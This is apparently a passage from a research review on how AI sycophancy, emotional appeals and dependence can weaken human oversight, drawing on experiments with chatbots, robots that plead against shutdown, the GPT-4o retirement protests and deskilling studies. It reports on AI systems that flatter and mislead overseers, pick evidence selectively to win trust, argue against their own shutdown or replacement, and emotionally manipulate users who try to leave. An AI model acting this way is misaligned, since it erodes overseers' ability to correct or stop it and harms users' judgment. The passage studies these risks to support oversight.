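The study doesn't show how much of these gaps came from the AI agreeing with participants. The other AI openly disapproved of what participants had done, so some of the gap in trust could come from people disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

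In the second experiment, all participants read replies written by an AI, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written the replies. Participants who believed they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less, but it changed their judgments just as much. Monitoring overseers with a questionnaire about trust could therefore be misleading, because an overseer could report distrusting an AI while following it as closely as a colleague who trusts it.

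### Three weeks of agreement

Testing whether the effect grows requires more than one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks, after randomly assigning them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, mostly questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

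Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70) and more inclined to act on the chatbot's advice.

Most of these differences did not grow over the three weeks. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot rose, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. People's intention to follow its advice did not rise. This is some evidence that people don't steadily become more deferential, but the study was short, and people who intend to follow an AI's advice about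 a friendship may still check its arithmetic.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral AI did. These results answer slightly different questions from the ones Cheng and colleagues asked, but they make it more likely that part of the large gap in those earlier experiments arose because the critical AI made people doubt themselves.

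Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Real conversations that users liked

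The experiments assign people to a chatbot, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied how people use one by choice. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that don't reflect their values, or acts against those values. Someone who values a forest but submits an AI-written comment in favor of clearing it is disempowered in the third way, even if they could have written their own comment.

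A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. A chatbot could distort a user's beliefs by confirming that their family is spying on them. It could distort their values if they ask whether their partner is a bad person and accept the verdict. It could distort their actions if they send romantic messages exactly as the chatbot wrote them.

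Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% (about one in 1,300) of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The other two kinds of disempowerment potential were rarer. Severe and moderate cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and less than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people don't always return to a chatbot to report what went wrong. Disempowerment potential was more common when the researchers also found conditions that might make harm more likely, such as dependence on the AI or emotional attachment to it.

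The low rate for software is weak evidence of whether developers still supervise their agents. The researchers first filtered out purely technical conversations, and their guidelines treat handing over a technical task as harmless, so a developer who approved 300 commands without reading them would usually not count as disempowered.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share they classified as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People were discussing risky topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics.

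The cause of the increase is unclear. It roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it built up over months instead of jumping on the release date. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about simple failures, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. Because the data don't link conversations by the same person, the trend can't show that anyone became more deferential.

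Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average for all three kinds of potential. The pattern held within each subject area, so differences between subjects, such as failures being easier to see in code than in marriage advice, don't fully explain it. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users thus seem to give lower ratings when they notice a harm, so some harmful conversations still get high ratings because the harm goes unnoticed.

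Users seldom pushed back in the conversations rated as having moderate or severe potential for distorted values or actions. This is partly a result of how the researchers defined those ratings, so it is not direct evidence that users were unwilling to disagree. They rated a conversation as severe if, for example, the user systematically handed over their moral judgment, and a user who argued with the chatbot would be less likely to meet that definition.

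### Debugging with a chatbot that agrees

Bo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to real oversight. They asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to improve two programs, each containing four planted errors. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. The highly sycophantic chatbot confirmed the student's mistaken ideas about what was wrong, while the other corrected them.

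With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing all the errors would have produced. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, and they spent more of their time following unhelpful advice.

Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often, and relied on both about equally often. The sycophantic chatbot doesn't seem to have made them more compliant, but its advice was worse and they didn't become more sceptical in response. If the same happened to someone overseeing an AI agent, the agent's error rate would rise but the override rate would not, so the overseer would catch a smaller share of the errors.

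Most of the students didn't realize anything was wrong. In interviews, 71% described no difference between the chatbots, and students rated the chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. They did notice that the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas. One student spent several turns fixing code unrelated to the real problem and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

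Another student rejected a correct explanation from the less sycophantic chatbot, then rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed. In an override log, that rejection would look like independent judgment. If a company chose its AI based on its staff's reliability ratings, a rating like this student's would count against the better chatbot.

The gap between 5% and 49% overstates what a company could gain by making an ordinary chatbot less sycophantic. Both chatbots received a list of the student's mistakes from another model, which had compared the student's ideas with the solutions. The less sycophantic chatbot could therefore correct errors that an ordinary one might not recognize. The students were also novices who worked on each program for only 10 to 15 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about experts or the effects of long use. The harm to students' beliefs was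 smaller among those who already used chatbots often, which is mildly encouraging, but this finding is based on very few people.

People who think carefully can still be misled by an AI that selects its evidence to please them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who reasons correctly from an AI's examples but doesn't know that the AI chose them to fit the person's existing hypothesis. Such a person is likely to become increasingly confident in a false belief, even if every example is true.

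This could affect an overseer such as the clerk who found 30 correct payments in a row. Finding them in a thorough check justified lowering the chance that the agent was the bad kind from 50% to 5%. Now suppose the clerk tells the agent that it seems reliable and asks for 30 typical payments, and the agent picks 30 correct ones because they support that view. If the clerk treats them as a random sample, the same calculation gives 5%. But even a bad agent has plenty of correct payments to choose from, so the clerk has learned nothing and should still put the chance at 50%.

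### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that would link sycophancy to overseer fatigue. If developers train an agent on tired overseers' approvals, its next version could be easier to approve and get even less scrutiny.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer tries two ways of describing 1,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. With detailed descriptions, the clerk stops 80 wrong payments and 18 correct ones, and approves 902. With short, confident descriptions, the clerk stops 50 wrong payments and 2 correct ones, and approves 948. Training on approvals would favor the short descriptions, even though the clerk approves 50 wrong payments with them instead of 20.

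The evidence for each link varies a good deal:

| Link | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers approve more over time | People supervising a coding agent blocked 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late | The early and late figures come from different people |
| Developers train on approvals | OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a reward in 2025 | These were ratings of a chatbot's answers, not approvals of an agent's actions |
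| Training on approvals makes outputs easier to approve | The OpenAI update was excessively sycophantic | The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had no strong effect either way |
| Such outputs weaken checking | Students followed bad advice from a sycophantic chatbot without noticing the sycophancy | The students worked for minutes, and the researchers didn't test whether they checked less afterwards |

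For the last link, Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. But it is still conjecture that all four links operate together and that each round makes the next one worse. Showing this would require following the same overseers as they used several versions of an agent.

A developer could break the loop by not training on overseers' approvals. Anthropic's relationship training moved toward this by using Claude as the grader. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that people have less chance to correct the system as AI feedback replaces human feedback. They would allow training on approvals only if the developer checks those approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the AI. In the payments example, the developer would reverse its choice if an audit found 50 errors behind the short descriptions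 and 20 behind the detailed ones.

The loop can occur without an AI trying to influence anyone, but *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) calls for evaluations of deliberate attempts to persuade the people who oversee AI.

### An experiment that measures overriding

Most of this research measures trust, agreement and how people judge themselves, and little of it measures whether people who have used a sycophantic AI later decline to override it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that repeated praise could lead people to trust an AI too much and stop checking its output. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

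Sycophancy could also make people more willing to intervene. An agent that gives in at the first objection makes intervening easy. A clerk who hears constant praise for their judgment may also become more confident about stopping payments, including correct ones, which would raise the false override rate. A study that recorded only trust could miss this.

A direct test would randomly assign clerks to one of two versions of the same payment agent for six months. Both versions would make the same payments and errors, but one would praise the clerk's judgment and agree with the clerk's comments, and the other would be neutral. Researchers would plant errors and payments they knew to be correct at the start and again in the last month. Each payment would go ahead unless the clerk stopped it.

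The clerk would first estimate the chance that each of these payments was wrong and then decide whether to stop it. Suppose that in the last month both groups' estimates for the planted errors averaged 70%, but clerks with the neutral agent stopped 80% of them and clerks with the sycophantic agent stopped 70%. If the two groups had started out alike and their estimates had the same distribution, the sycophantic agent would have made clerks less willing to act on what they believed. If its users instead gave lower estimates, the agent would have affected what they noticed or how they interpreted it.

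Half of the test payments should come with a description in the agent's usual style, and the other half with a plain description that is the same for all clerks. If clerks with the sycophantic agent stopped fewer errors than the other clerks even when the description was plain, the months of use would have changed the clerks themselves. If the difference appeared only with the agent's usual wording, changing that wording might be enough to fix it.

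Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% takes about 294 planted errors per group if every answer is independent. With eight errors per clerk and a correlation of 0.1 between one clerk's answers, it takes about 500 errors, or 63 clerks, per group. Ibrahim and colleagues lost about 16% of their chatbot users in three weeks, so a six-month study should probably start with at least 100 clerks per group. Comparing the plain and usual descriptions separately would take about one and a half times as many clerks, because each clerk would see only four errors of each type. Afterwards, the researchers could switch everyone to the neutral agent for a month and plant more errors to see whether those who had used the sycophantic agent recovered.

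## Experiments in which people are asked to switch a machine off

Most research on sycophancy measures what people think of an AI, but a much smaller group of experiments measures whether people will switch off a robot, which is the most drastic intervention an overseer can make. In the best-known of these experiments, the robot objects to being switched off.

### A robot that pleaded

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a cat-like robot 38 centimetres tall. The robot suggested clever moves to some participants and poor moves to others. It was polite to some and pushy with others. The written instructions said that participants would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

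When the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie, the robot began to plead, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The off switch was a dial, and the robot's speech slowed as the participant turned it. Participants were free to leave the robot on, but all 38 people in the analysis switched it off. They differed in how long they took, from the order until the dial reached "off":

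| | Polite robot | Pushy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clever suggestions | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

People took about three times as long to switch off the clever, polite robot as the pushy one that played badly. Turning the dial took only a second or two, so nearly all of the delay came before they started turning it. In a radio story carried by KAZU (2013), Bartneck recalled participants apologizing to the robot, telling it they really had to switch it off now, and then still not doing it.

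Each group had only 8 to 11 people, and according to the paper, the results should be interpreted with great care. Individuals varied so much that the true gap in average delay between the slowest and fastest groups could be anywhere from about 3 to 42 seconds. Because the robot pleaded with every participant, the experiment can't show how much of the delay the plea caused.

### An objection that some people accepted

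Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. The 85 people in the analysis, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their tastes. The robot joked and talked about itself with some of them and kept to the task with the others. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the cases, the robot cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of staying in the dark.

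Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Among people who switched the robot off, those who had heard the objection took 10.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who hadn't.

The 14 people who left the robot on gave their reasons, some more than one. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice. Two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. People can also leave a machine on because they are curious or unsure about the controls, reasons that have little to do with sympathy for it.

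People who heard the objection took 14.4 seconds to switch off the task-focused robot and only 6.2 seconds to switch off the sociable one, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected the objection to work best for the sociable robot. Without an objection, people took four or five seconds to switch off either robot. The researchers suggest that an emotional outburst from the task-focused robot puzzled people, who needed time to make sense of it, so some of the hesitation may have been confusion.

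The finding applies only to how long people took to switch the robot off, since the robot's manner made no clear difference to how many left it on. A few very slow people may also account for much of the 14.4-second average, because the standard deviation in that group was 15.4 seconds. People who liked the robot more were not slower to switch it off, but they felt more stress afterwards.

### When someone has given an order

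Horstmann's participants were not disobeying anyone when they left the robot on. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) came closest to replicating the experiment in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, but they gave a clear instruction, telling 106 students in Hungary to switch Nao off at the end of a short navigation task. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

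Thirty-five of them (33%) did not switch it off at that point. This is close to Horstmann's 30%, even though these students had been told what to do. But the 35 include students who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that switching the robot off wouldn't harm it. According to the paper, everyone eventually switched it off, so the experimenter's reassurance seems to have been enough.

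The experiment also varied the students' role. Some supervised the robot's moves, some worked with it as equals, and some only talked to it. Of the 35 supervisors, 10 left the robot on, compared with 25 of the 71 others. These numbers are too small to show whether supervising makes people more likely to switch the robot off. The role did affect timing, as supervisors were quicker to reject the robot's plea and slower to accept it.

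Orders can also make people do things to a robot that trouble them. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck's group that copied Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter urges participants to give a "student" increasingly strong electric shocks. Every participant gave the robot student the maximum shock, though they showed compassion for it and seemed uncomfortable. In Milgram's corresponding experiment, where the student was a person pretending to be shocked, 40% of participants gave the maximum.

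An overseer will therefore probably carry out a manager's order to shut a system down, perhaps after a pause. But overseers often have to decide for themselves whether to shut a system down, and these experiments don't test that. The experimenter always raised the idea of switching the robot off, and the robot had done nothing wrong, so participants had no evidence of a problem.

### What hesitation time adds

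Everyone in Bartneck and colleagues' four groups obeyed, but the groups differed in how long they took. Similarly, a clerk who still stops every bad payment but takes longer over it each month might be getting closer to letting one through. That is a guess, because none of these experiments followed people to see whether those who hesitated longest were the first to refuse later.

The average switch-off time can mislead when some people refuse. Horstmann and colleagues left refusals out of their averages because there was no switch-off time to record. Suppose ten overseers take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 seconds to switch a machine off, an average of 11 seconds. Six months later, the three slowest refuse and the other seven haven't changed. The average is now 8 seconds, so the group appears to have become more willing. An investigator can avoid this by reporting the share of people who have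 switched the machine off after 5, 10 and 30 seconds, counting those who refuse as not having switched it off.

How long people take to switch a robot off also depends on things other than reluctance. Bartneck's timing included the robot's pleading, but Horstmann's started only after the robot had finished objecting, so their times aren't comparable. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Horstmann's robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt at the button, but the researchers sensibly measured the time to the first push.

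The most useful interval to measure would be the time between the clerk marking a payment as suspicious and pressing stop, because it excludes the time spent reading the invoice. Suppose this interval grows from 3 seconds in January to 12 in June. If the clerk also takes 9 seconds longer to approve a payment after marking it, the software has probably become slower or the cases harder. If only the stops take longer, reluctance is a better explanation.

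### Objections that sound reasonable

A language model can give practical reasons against a shutdown, as well as say it is afraid of the dark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a behavior called shutdown avoidance, in which a user is considering switching off or replacing an AI system and the model argues against it, for example by citing the risks of changing over, the money already spent, or the knowledge the organisation would lose. The definition is for testing models, and no published experiment seems to have measured how people respond to such arguments when they can switch the system off.

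An experiment that asks people to switch a machine off would have to allow for good reasons not to. Stopping a payroll agent halfway through a run could leave half the staff unpaid, so an overseer who waits for it to finish may be right. Researchers could show all overseers the same evidence of a fault, then give some a sound reason to wait, others an unsound one and the rest none. It would be a worrying sign if overseers given the unsound reason waited more often after six months with the agent than at the start, while a group that hadn't used it showed no such change.

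### The protests over GPT-4o

The closest real-world parallel to these experiments involved GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, but restored it within days after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice.

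In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example by calling it a friend. One user wrote of a chatbot persona, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described relying on the model, mainly for work. Only 41% of posts fitted any of Lai's ten categories, and about two thirds of those expressed attachment.

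Many people also objected to how OpenAI made the change. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but they were not clearly more likely to express grief. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", about half mentioned rights.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages over eight months. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement. A post could count towards two of these reasons.

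Neither study shows how common such attachment is. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and people who don't mind losing a model have little reason to post about it. People also write for effect on social media. But a small group may still matter, since OpenAI reversed its first decision to retire GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make attachment a safety problem. The second time, protests didn't save GPT-4o, even though posting was at its highest in the period Wu studied.

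Some companion apps respond emotionally when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to farewell messages from six such platforms. The manipulative replies hinted at something the user would miss, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or suggested that the user couldn't leave without the chatbot's permission. GPT-4o wrote the users' side of these conversations, so they don't show how people react. Closing an app is also a much smaller step than shutting a system down, but like the robot's plea in Horstmann's experiment, the replies come when a person is about to end the interaction.

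### From consumers to overseers

Unlike someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year, a clerk who supervises a payment agent didn't choose it, seldom talks to it about anything personal, and has a duty to stop its mistakes. Stopping one payment also leaves the agent running. Consumers' attachment to chatbots therefore provides little evidence about everyday overrides. It is more relevant to the rare decision to retire a system that many people use, because whoever makes that decision may have to overrule customers or colleagues who want to keep it.

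Switching off a machine can be unpleasant even when it isn't a companion. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm after it had spent about two minutes moving as if interested in their work. For half of them, the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and 17 of those 20 described the arm in terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and only 3 of 20 described that negatively. Apparently nobody refused, and the unpleasantness came after the decision. The experience could make someone slower to switch a machine off a second time, but Oberlender and Erel didn't test repeated shutdowns.

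The obvious weakness of all the robot experiments is that participants met an unfamiliar machine only briefly. None of the Hungarian students had personal experience of humanoid robots. Leaving the robot on had no downside, so it was an easy way to be kind, and someone who spared a harmless robot might well switch off one that was about to injure a colleague. An overseer who shuts a machine down every evening may also stop noticing its pleas. Habituation would then make people more willing to intervene, whereas it usually makes them less willing.

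But familiarity could also strengthen the effect. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 chatbot users, whose relationships with the chatbots generally formed gradually as they kept talking. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who described their AI as a partner or family member wrote with more intense distress when it changed or disappeared. The low stakes also gave participants less reason to leave the robot on, because switching it off didn't halt anyone's work. An office that depends on its agent has a much stronger reason to leave it on than participants who heard a robot say it was afraid of the dark.

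Horstmann and colleagues suggest comparing people who switch a robot off after every session with people whose robot shuts itself down. After three months, researchers could give both groups the same evidence of a dangerous fault, have the robot object to being switched off, and measure who stops it and how quickly. If practice makes shutdown easier, the first group should stop the robot sooner.

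### Reluctance that is not a fault

Some people left the robot on for moral reasons. One of Horstmann's participants said a good human doesn't want to put anyone in a position to feel fear. The belief that the robot could feel fear was mistaken, because the researchers had written its line. But a person could think carefully about a more advanced machine, conclude that it might have interests of its own, and object to erasing it permanently. Such beliefs seem to affect behavior. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Spatola in which people who believed mind and body are separate were more likely to switch a robot off.

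A measure of whether people are becoming less willing to intervene shouldn't count a considered moral view as a fault. One precaution is to ask overseers about their views at the start, since a view they already held can't explain a later drop in how often they intervene. Another is to offer a pause that preserves the machine's memory. Bartneck's participants believed they were destroying the robot's personality, which gave them a reason to hesitate that most overseers won't have. If 20% of overseers refuse to delete a faulty agent but only 2% refuse to pause it, most of the objection is to deletion, and nearly all overseers are still willing to stop the agent.

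An overseer who refuses, for moral reasons, even to pause a dangerous system still leaves people unprotected. The employer should put someone else in charge of the off switch, but has no grounds for calling the overseer careless.

The hardest case is an overseer who comes to hold such a view through working with the machine. An agent that often talks about its own fears could persuade people by argument or just wear them down. Researchers could compare its overseers with those of an otherwise identical agent that never mentions fear. This would show whether the talk had changed overseers' willingness to stop the agent, but not whether their new view was wrong.

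## Studies of dependence: what happens when the AI is taken away

When an office depends on its AI agent, a simple rule shows how the cost of stopping it raises the overseer's threshold for acting. If stopping the agent prevents the harm, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds a break-even level:

break-even chance = cost of stopping ÷ harm if a faulty agent keeps running

Suppose the clerk suspects that the payment agent has begun to mix up suppliers' bank details, a fault that would cost the firm £5,000 by the end of the day. In January, two colleagues can make the day's payments by hand for £500, so the clerk should stop the agent if the chance of a fault is above 10%. By June the firm has cut those colleagues' jobs, and a day without the agent costs £3,000 in overtime and late fees, which raises the threshold to 60%. The threshold rose because of the staff cuts, not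 because the clerk became careless. If a day without the agent cost more than £5,000, the clerk would save the firm money by leaving it on even when certain that it was faulty.

Dependence involves more than staffing. A clerk who uses an AI agent to make payments may have lost the skill to check or make them well without it, or may still have the skill but doubt it. The office may also have lost its fallback, meaning the people, time and procedures for doing the work another way. Lost skill damages oversight most, because it makes the agent's faults harder to notice as well as making a stoppage more disruptive.

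Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, found signs of all three. They had ten heavy users of language models in South Korea keep a diary while working without them for four days. One described themself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student who had only ever coded with ChatGPT said they didn't think they could code alone. Participants also felt that asking other people for help was an imposition, so a fallback that most office workers take for granted had weakened. Some put tasks off until the four days were over, dropped them, or accepted lower standards. Oh and colleagues interpret these gaps as adaptation to a new tool rather than as lost skill. The study describes dependence but can't show how common it is, because it had only ten participants, who were chosen because they were dependent.

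### Endoscopists on days without the AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the day.

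*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

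The main objection is that something else changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload could have tired the doctors. But Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients on the waiting list. The study counted only those patients, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. The change in patients seems the more serious problem, since people from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find.

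On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% from before it was introduced. The doctors may have lost skill, but the results would be the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas, lowering the rate without AI to about 22%, and the AI then added three points.

About two thirds of the fall came from five of the 19 doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The other 14 doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by ones closer to the average.

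Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, call this kind of change "skill reallocation", in which people practise less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as generating hypotheses rather than settling them.

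### What later colonoscopy studies found

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss remains once the AI has gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. This table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

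| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change between the first phase and the last in either group. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error just excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but a fall from 28% to about 23% is within it.

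Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear over time once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial, unlike the Polish study, also did not count the smallest growths. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so the fall was mainly in less dangerous growths.

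Other studies also give evidence against lasting harm. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors in Japan for three years and found that their detection rate without AI did not fall, though growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors working without the AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it, and suggests that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. That would be a harm from using the AI rather than from losing it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later got better results, but it included only six endoscopists.

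### Giving up on fractions

Randomized experiments avoid most of the Polish study's problems, though they cover minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked through about a dozen fraction problems, some of them with an AI that would give the answer on request. The AI group then lost access without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a decision not to try.

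| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

The second experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the group with it, because the AI could solve the problems for people who couldn't. In the second, they fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3, which could be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse and gave up more often after losing the AI.

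The effect was concentrated among people who had asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, they made up 61% of the AI group and skipped 13% of the last problems, compared with 5% for people who had asked for hints. They had done about as well as the others on the opening test, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have been less interested in fractions from the start.

By the time of the test, the people who used AI had had less practice than the others. They hadn't forgotten fractions in fifteen minutes. Skipping problems is more relevant to overseers, who sometimes have to redo part of an AI's work to check it. If a few minutes of easy answers make people less inclined to start a problem, an overseer might approve the work without redoing any of it, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

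Evidence on how people learn skills over longer periods is less settled. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse later without it, though a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. They say that small samples limit two other much-discussed studies, one by Shen and Tamkin on programmers and one by Kosmyna and others on the brain activity of essay writers. Brain activity is also hard to interpret, because people's brains would probably work less hard while a chatbot did part of the writing, and a lower reading would not show that they had lost the ability to write. Their performance once the chatbot is gone is better evidence, but estimating it well requires larger samples.

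Comparing ordinary work with a test can also mislead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be used as a measure of dependence. To measure dependence, an employer would need to set the same kind of task, under the same conditions, at the start and again months later.

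### Developers who kept tasks back

The most direct evidence that people are unwilling to work without AI came from an experiment that this unwillingness partly spoiled. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid programmers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Some programmers refused to join. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when AI was not allowed, and one finished none of those tasks.

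METR had paid $150 an hour in its previous study, so some of the refusals may have been about money. The 30–50% is a share of programmers, not tasks, and METR thinks only a minority of tasks were left out of the study.

The missing tasks matter because they are the ones on which stopping the AI would add the most time. Among programmers who had taken part in both studies, METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no saving. By that estimate, working without AI would take about 22% longer. But one programmer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. The average delay from stopping the AI can therefore look modest even when some tasks would take ten times as long.

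None of this shows that the programmers had lost skill. METR attributes the reluctance mainly to higher expectations of what AI can do, and as AI improves, people give up more by working without it, even if their own ability hasn't changed. Timing people on a standard task without AI, in January and again in June, would help to distinguish lost skill from better AI. If they take as long as before but are more reluctant to give up the AI, the AI has probably improved. If they take longer, they have probably lost skill.

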